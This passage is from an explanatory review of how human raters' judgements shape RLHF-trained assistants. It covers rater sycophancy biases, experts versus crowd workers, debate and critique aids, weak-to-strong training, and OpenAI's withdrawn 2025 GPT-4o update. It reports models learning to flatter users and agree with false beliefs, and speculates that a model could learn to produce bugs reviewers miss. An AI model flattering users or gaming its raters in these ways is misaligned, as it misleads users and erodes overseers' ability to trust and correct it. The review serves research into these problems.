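If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, it gives agreement a higher average reward whenever B is positive, and light training then makes the model agree more. The logarithm in B gives a lot of weight to pairs on which raters are nearly unanimous. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is blatantly false. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but B is about −0.09, so light training discourages agreement. Raters who reliably reject the worst falsehoods can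 therefore offset their own mild preference for flattery, at least while training is light. Heavy training depends more on the few answers with the highest rewards, and these may be sycophantic even when B is negative.

The effect also depends on how often the model agrees with a particular false belief before training. If it almost never does, there is very little agreement for training to amplify.

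Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. When they scored these with publicly available reward models, the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more accurate on the rest.

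These tests used only questions with a false belief, and half of the answers agreed with it on purpose. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at what raters had actually chosen in three large data sets. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowd workers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users on their own questions, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set, its verdicts matched those of human experts 93% of the time. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable:

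| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data are only weak evidence that raters teach models to flatter, because the preference for agreement is small and often appears where agreeing is correct. Both points are true, but a small preference can still matter. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, slightly more than the 56% that was enough to spread the leap-year bug. A reward model may also learn a general preference for agreement from the many comparisons where agreeing is correct, and then apply it where agreeing is wrong.

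Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, since voters there judge answers to their own questions and favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by 23 points. However, the three data sets differ in many other ways, including the questions and the models that answered them.

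Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty to subtract from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that it stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. To apply it, though, developers need to know which beliefs are false, and a non-expert rater may not know this. The penalty helps most with common misconceptions that developers can look up.

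Sycophancy can come from human raters, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces some of it to the model that writes the example answers for training. The researchers asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then told the models they were wrong and counted how often they changed their answers. A developer who replaced every rater with an expert could still end up with a sycophantic model if another sycophantic model wrote the example answers.

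### Specialists and crowd workers as raters

Hiring experts is one way to catch errors that non-experts miss. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared the two groups on answers with deliberately added flaws and rated the answers on the Elo scale used in chess. For accuracy, crowd workers gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a rating of 955, which means the correct answers would win about 51% of direct comparisons. Experts were much better at spotting factual errors, though they missed some, and both groups had trouble noticing spelling and grammar errors.

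More recent data show a smaller difference between experts and crowd workers, and a lot of disagreement among the experts themselves. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant subject (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. He therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. On 9.2% of these, the experts and the crowd workers picked opposite winners. On another 14.4%, one group called a tie and the other didn't.

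If the experts were always right and the crowd workers' reversals fell at random, a reward model would need about 1.5 times as many crowd labels as expert labels, by the rule from the theory section. Using crowd workers would then save money if experts cost several times as much. But pairs on which both groups agree internally are probably easier than average, so the real difference may be larger. The reversals may also be systematic, for example if crowd workers regularly miss the same kind of medical error. Jha's data don't show whether either is the case, because there is no independent record of which answer was better.

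The six models ranked in the same order under expert labels and crowd labels, but Jha warns that this was partly luck. Changing the group of raters moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart, which gave them a 38% chance of swapping places. He estimates that the same change would alter a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. Training a reward model is more sensitive to disagreements between raters than ranking is, because the reward model learns from every label separately. Jha expects the disagreements to carry over into trained models but did not train any.

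He also tested three language models as judges. All three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Developers who replace crowd workers with a model may therefore get judgments close to the crowd's at a lower price.

In some fields, experts and non-experts differ in taste as well as ability. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected judgements of literary prose from 28 people with training in creative writing and 516 other readers with a college education. When the AI worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred human writing, while the general readers thought the AI's prose was better written. Agreement on quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. The trained readers were applying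 a shared standard, which would have been much easier for a reward model to learn. The gap between the groups closed after developers trained the AI further on books. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that both groups then preferred the AI's writing, perhaps because the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had noticed were gone.

Experts don't always judge answers by accuracy, the quality that only they can assess. On *MedArena* (2026), a website where clinicians compare models' answers to their own medical questions, they cited depth, detail and clarity more often than accuracy when explaining their choices. That may be because both answers were usually accurate. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to patients' questions. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate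 and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. With so few raters, both patterns could be due to chance.

All of these studies compare judgements. The most important test for RLHF would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on experts' labels and one on crowd workers' labels of the same answers, and compare them. Such experiments appear to be missing even in 2026, partly because few data sets allow them. Jha found that in one of two other well-known collections, no two people had rated the same answer, and that the other no longer included the raters' identities.

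*RE-PO* (2025) trained models on MultiPref's mix of expert and crowd-worker labels while estimating how reliable each of the 227 raters was. For a model with eight billion parameters, the win rate against a reference model rose from 39.3% to 44.4%. This suggests that differences between raters affect the finished model, but it doesn't show whether the reliable raters were the experts. An automatic judge decided the wins, and if it favours crowd workers, as Jha's three judges did, it may undervalue what experts add. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) hired specialists in science, programming and various languages. Reward models trained on its labels led two standard benchmarks, but the study doesn't separate the effect of using specialists from the effect of adding new data. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites several studies to argue that reward models often already outperform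 non-expert raters, so only the best human labels can still improve them. If that is right, an ordinary rater's unaided opinion has become less useful as models have improved.

### Helping a non-expert to judge

The main reply to these problems is that non-experts may judge well with help. A person who would never think of leap years can still confirm the bug once someone points to 29 February. This works whenever checking a specific objection is easier than finding it.

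A language model can write a critique, which is a list of such objections. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), researchers at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a critic trained with RLHF reviewed code written by language models. People preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the errors had occurred naturally. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which can lead a rater to reject good code. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

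With a single critic, a rater who can't check an objection has to take it on trust. Debate adds an opponent. With the date program, it might go like this:

1. One model argues that the program is correct, and a second model argues that it is not.
2. The second model claims that the program gives 365 days from 1 January 2024 to 1 January 2025, when the answer should be 366.
3. The first model has to answer this specific claim or change the subject.
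4. The judge, who knows nothing about programming, checks the two dates on a calendar and decides.

Debate rests on the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws in them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people who had read a long story debated the answer to a question about it in front of judges who had not read it. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as the debaters and marked which of their quotations came from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected the debaters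 for persuasiveness.

The raters in the study by Wen and colleagues heard only one side, so they were more like the judges with a single adviser. The study's results therefore don't contradict the debate results, even though both came from questions about long stories in the same collection.

Debate also failed to help people in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), where they did no better with written arguments for both answers and a round of counter-arguments than without them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker models as the judges. Debate clearly helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters could quote. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. The mixed results are more relevant to raters of proofs and programs, who usually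 have the whole answer in front of them but lack the skill to assess it.

As Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024, most research on such aids had not tested them on subtle errors that mislead people, although the 2022 work on critiques had. A critic that finds ordinary bugs may do worse against a model that has learned during training to produce bugs that reviewers overlook.

### Training a model on the judgements

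Helping people judge more accurately doesn't automatically produce a better model. The reward model still has to learn the difference from the labels, and training will push the policy to exploit whatever errors remain. The experiments on critiques and debate above measured how well people or models judged, but did not train an assistant on the improved judgements.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) did take the next step, as far as the reward model. Its developers had the same people check the labels on three comparable sets of answer pairs with different amounts of help, then trained a reward model on each set. The scores are averages over standard tests of how well a reward model picks the better answer:

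| Help for the raters | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| Starting point, before these labels | 71.0 |
| None beyond the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Notes on the task and what a good answer needs, written by a language model | 72.1 |
| Full procedure, with search engines and leading language models as well | 74.2 |

Unaided checking added 0.4 points, which could be due to differences between the three sets, since these alone accounted for up to 0.6 points in an earlier check. The full procedure added 3.2 points with the same raters, so the tools and guidance added more than unaided checking did. Part of the gain may have come from the language models' own knowledge. But when the developers had language models check the labels without people, the score rose by only 0.1, so the raters seem to have contributed too.

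In the same project, adding checked comparisons kept raising the reward model's score, while adding 12 million unchecked comparisons failed to improve on the starting model. Reversing the labels that the checks had identified as wrong, and adding those pairs back, raised the score further. The theory predicts these results if many of the errors in ordinary preference data are systematic.

Some developers instead let a language model judge by a written standard, which avoids human raters' biases but can introduce others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into marking instructions. They picked values that seemed likely to encourage flattery and trained a small model on the resulting marks. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained on instructions that played those values down. Randomly chosen values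 raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The people who write the instructions therefore need some expertise, as they did in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

Weak-to-strong training accepts that the labels will contain mistakes and relies on the model to see past them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small models to stand in for human supervisors. A small model labelled examples, a much larger one trained on those labels, and the researchers compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels:

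gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor).

For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, its student 75% and a student trained on correct labels 90%, training has recovered half of the gap. The student can become more accurate than its supervisor because it has already learned a lot about the subject. It learns from the labels which task to do, and if the supervisor's mistakes follow no simple pattern, the task is easier to learn than the mistakes. REALM relied on the same kind of prior knowledge to tell one good annotator from two bad ones.

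On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. This required a training method that favored GPT-4's own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. Results were much worse on the task closest to RLHF, in which the large model learned a reward model for ChatGPT from a small model's preferences. Ordinary training on that task typically recovered only about 10% of the performance gap between the two models.

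A student model may also be more likely to copy people's mistakes than a small model's. If raters consistently approve programs that ignore leap years, a capable student could easily learn that pattern, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn. The student might then predict very accurately what its raters will approve, even for programs it could identify as wrong.

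## Records of deployed assistants trained on people's ratings

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of the people whose judgements they had used to train their early assistants. Both companies hired contractors online but chose them in very different ways. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed what five leading developers had disclosed and found far less information about the raters of later models.

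### OpenAI's screened contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors from Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI supplied the ratings. Applicants had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. They also wrote replies to delicate requests and named the groups about which they could recognise offensive speech. None of the criteria concerned knowledge of medicine, law or programming. The researchers generally told contractors to skip requests beyond their expertise.

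Any two of these contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which OpenAI hired without screening, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have made raters more consistent. If each rater errs at random with probability e, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Agreement of 72.6% then implies that each rater errs about 16% of the time. By the rule from the theory section, such raters must supply about 2.2 times as many labels as perfect raters.

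An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), suggests that many of the errors were random. Single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77%. If everyone, including the researchers, made independent errors at the same rate, the majority would agree with the researchers about 78% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed, so some of the disagreement must have come from oversights or different standards that a conversation could resolve. However, agreement can't reveal an error that everyone shares, such as the missed leap-year bug.

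The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. The unscreened group preferred them about as often. When an answer was supposed to use only the text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A careful reader can check for this kind of error without special knowledge.

Some of InstructGPT's faults came from the instructions Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors. During training, they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The finished model usually obeyed harmful requests, which they call perhaps its greatest limitation. They also asked contractors to reward humility, and suspect that this taught the model to hedge. Asked what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict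 this accurately. More expert raters following the same instructions might have produced the same faults.

### Anthropic's crowd workers

Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), researchers recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, and later through Upwork. They looked at the 20 or so most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and didn't select workers by the quality of their ratings.

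The workers chatted with the assistant and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the worse one. When the researchers rated about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. If both groups made random errors equally often, each was wrong about 24% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the workers were wrong 37% of the time and would need about 15 times as many labels as perfect raters. But neither figure is a true error rate if the workers had a different idea of helpfulness than the researchers.

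The largest reward model matched the researchers' judgments slightly more often than the workers did, as expected if some of the workers' errors had averaged out. Other errors could not average out, such as the workers' frequent preference for replies containing web addresses that didn't work. Anthropic's detailed instructions warned that the assistant frequently invented websites, and workers needed no expertise to check an address by clicking on it.

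In one test, the reward model also strongly preferred a confident answer containing an error to an admission of ignorance. A user asked how US presidential elections work. In one reply the assistant said it didn't know, and in the other it gave a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. Anthropic's researchers wrote the example themselves, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

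Bai and colleagues also tried having workers review each other's conversations. Workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because the replies were harder to compare. A company that dismissed raters for low agreement could therefore lose the people who supplied its most demanding material.

### Three jobs for a rater

Coyne argues that OpenAI and Anthropic were asking their raters to do different jobs. OpenAI's contractors mainly extended the designers' judgement to cases that the designers had no time to consider. Anthropic's workers supplied evidence about what was helpful or harmful. Raters could also have authority to decide a question on behalf of the public. Expertise matters differently in each case:

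| Rater's job | Example of a question | Who is qualified | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Someone who can predict the designers' choice | Someone has misread the designers |
| Supply evidence about a fact | Is this dose of medicine correct? | Someone who knows the subject | Someone is wrong |
| Supply evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat this song lyric? | A representative sample, or a good judge of local opinion | People hold different views |
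| Exercise authority | Should the assistant take a stance on a political controversy? | A representative group | The group needs a fair way to decide |

A layperson can become an expert at applying a company's rules by studying them. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta selected raters for this ability with four tests, one of which required candidates to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers. Such a test works badly for questions of fact, because a pharmacist who knew more about a drug than the test's designers could fail for judging answers correctly. Anthropic's preference for raters who write well doesn't select for knowledge of drugs either.

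Where raters have authority over how an assistant should behave, experts' ratings count no more than anyone else's, and removing raters who disagree with the designers defeats the purpose of asking them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their 40 contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect, so the contractors had a weak claim to this authority.

Coyne criticises both projects for mixing the jobs. OpenAI asked raters whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard to apply. He recommends giving separate questions to separate raters. For a reply to a patient, a pharmacist could check the dose, a trained contractor could check the tone, and a sample of the public could say whether anything was offensive. Coyne leaves open how much each verdict should count.

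Developers who collect ratings from users usually get one click that covers all of these questions. A user who presses "thumbs up" knows better than anyone whether she liked the answer, but she may not know whether it was correct.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company was concerned about the effects on mental health, emotional dependence and risky behaviour. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring that included users' feedback, it had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

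OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

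Separate tests can miss this. Suppose an honest answer normally earns one point more than a flattering one. Users' ratings reduce that lead by 0.6 points, and some other change reduces it by another 0.6. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.4 points, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Removing either change would put the honest answer back ahead, so calling users' ratings the only cause would be misleading.

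Before release, OpenAI also tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests looked good too, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers, who were experienced model designers and knew OpenAI's written rules for its models well, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

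There is therefore better evidence that user feedback led OpenAI to release the model than that it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI plainly states that feedback led to the release, but says only that feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It calls this explanation an early assessment. An effect on sycophancy is plausible, especially since voters on Chatbot Arena also favoured agreeable answers to their own questions. But OpenAI did not report results from training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious test.

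It is also unclear how new the use of these ratings was. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs ratings as a normal part of teaching its models. In its later account, it called the reward based on them an addition. Ryan Lowe, who worked on InstructGPT and had since left OpenAI, thought this was the first reward of its kind. In comments that *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes, he called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

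In a later case of a reward with unexpected effects, OpenAI could identify the source. TechRadar's *Sam Altman just dropped a big hint that GPT-6 is coming soon* (2026) quotes the company's explanation of why its models had started to mention goblins. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures, and the habit spread. This explanation is much more informative than a list of several changes that may have combined, because it identifies one incentive.

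The GPT-4o episode is strong evidence that a training problem can reach the public despite user tests and expert review. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI's accounts of the episode don't include an estimate of how many people the update harmed or how seriously.

### How developers combine judgements now

Developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 describe a mixture of human and automatic judgements:

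| Source of judgement | Stated uses |
|---|---|
| Users | A reward signal in the withdrawn GPT-4o update; trials of new versions before release (OpenAI) |
| Crowd workers | Choosing preferred answers, safety evaluation and attempts to provoke bad behaviour (Anthropic) |
| Specialists | Creating examples of professional work; trying out models before release (OpenAI) |
| Automatic tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality (OpenAI); biological risks (Anthropic) |
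| Other models | Generating examples for reasoning, coding and safety (OpenAI); ranking answers by written principles (Anthropic) |

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the company's fullest recent list of training data sources. They include people's interactions with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, unless those people have opted out, and material generated by older OpenAI models. The company also worked with "experienced professionals" to create data representing real office work. These professionals may have written examples instead of rating answers, so they did not necessarily replace lay raters. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also mentions information from users, human trainers and researchers, without separating their roles.

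After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases. It also said it would block a release based on testers' impressions, even if users' ratings were good. This gives specialists more say over what reaches the public but doesn't change who supplies the training signal. Chalkidis notes that OpenAI also said it had trained GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy.

Anthropic still uses crowd workers, who choose preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to make models misbehave, according to its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It aims the final stages of training at the values in a written constitution. Toloka, a data-labelling company, reports in its blog post *Claude models explained* that the constitution's principles help to generate example conversations and rankings of answers. Here a model applies the principles, but people at Anthropic write them. In Coyne's terms,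 these people are extending their own judgement through a program instead of through contractors.

Companies can also save specialists' time for the cases that seem to need it most. Anthropic used only automated tests to check Opus 5 for biological risks, without sessions in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour, because it judged its existing model Claude Mythos 5 to be more capable in this area.

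These documents are weak evidence about what lay ratings contribute, although they describe real products with very many users. They omit how many raters of each kind took part, how often they agreed and how much weight their judgements were given. A better assistant in 2026 doesn't show that specialists teach better than crowd workers, because so much else changed between releases. None of these records describes two otherwise identical assistants, one trained with ordinary people's ratings and one without.

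Specialists may also struggle to judge the newest models unaided. On a multiple-choice test of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, while the experts who took the test averaged 0.221. An expert with enough time and good references could still check many of the model's answers, but one who quickly chooses between two answers might be little better informed than a layperson.
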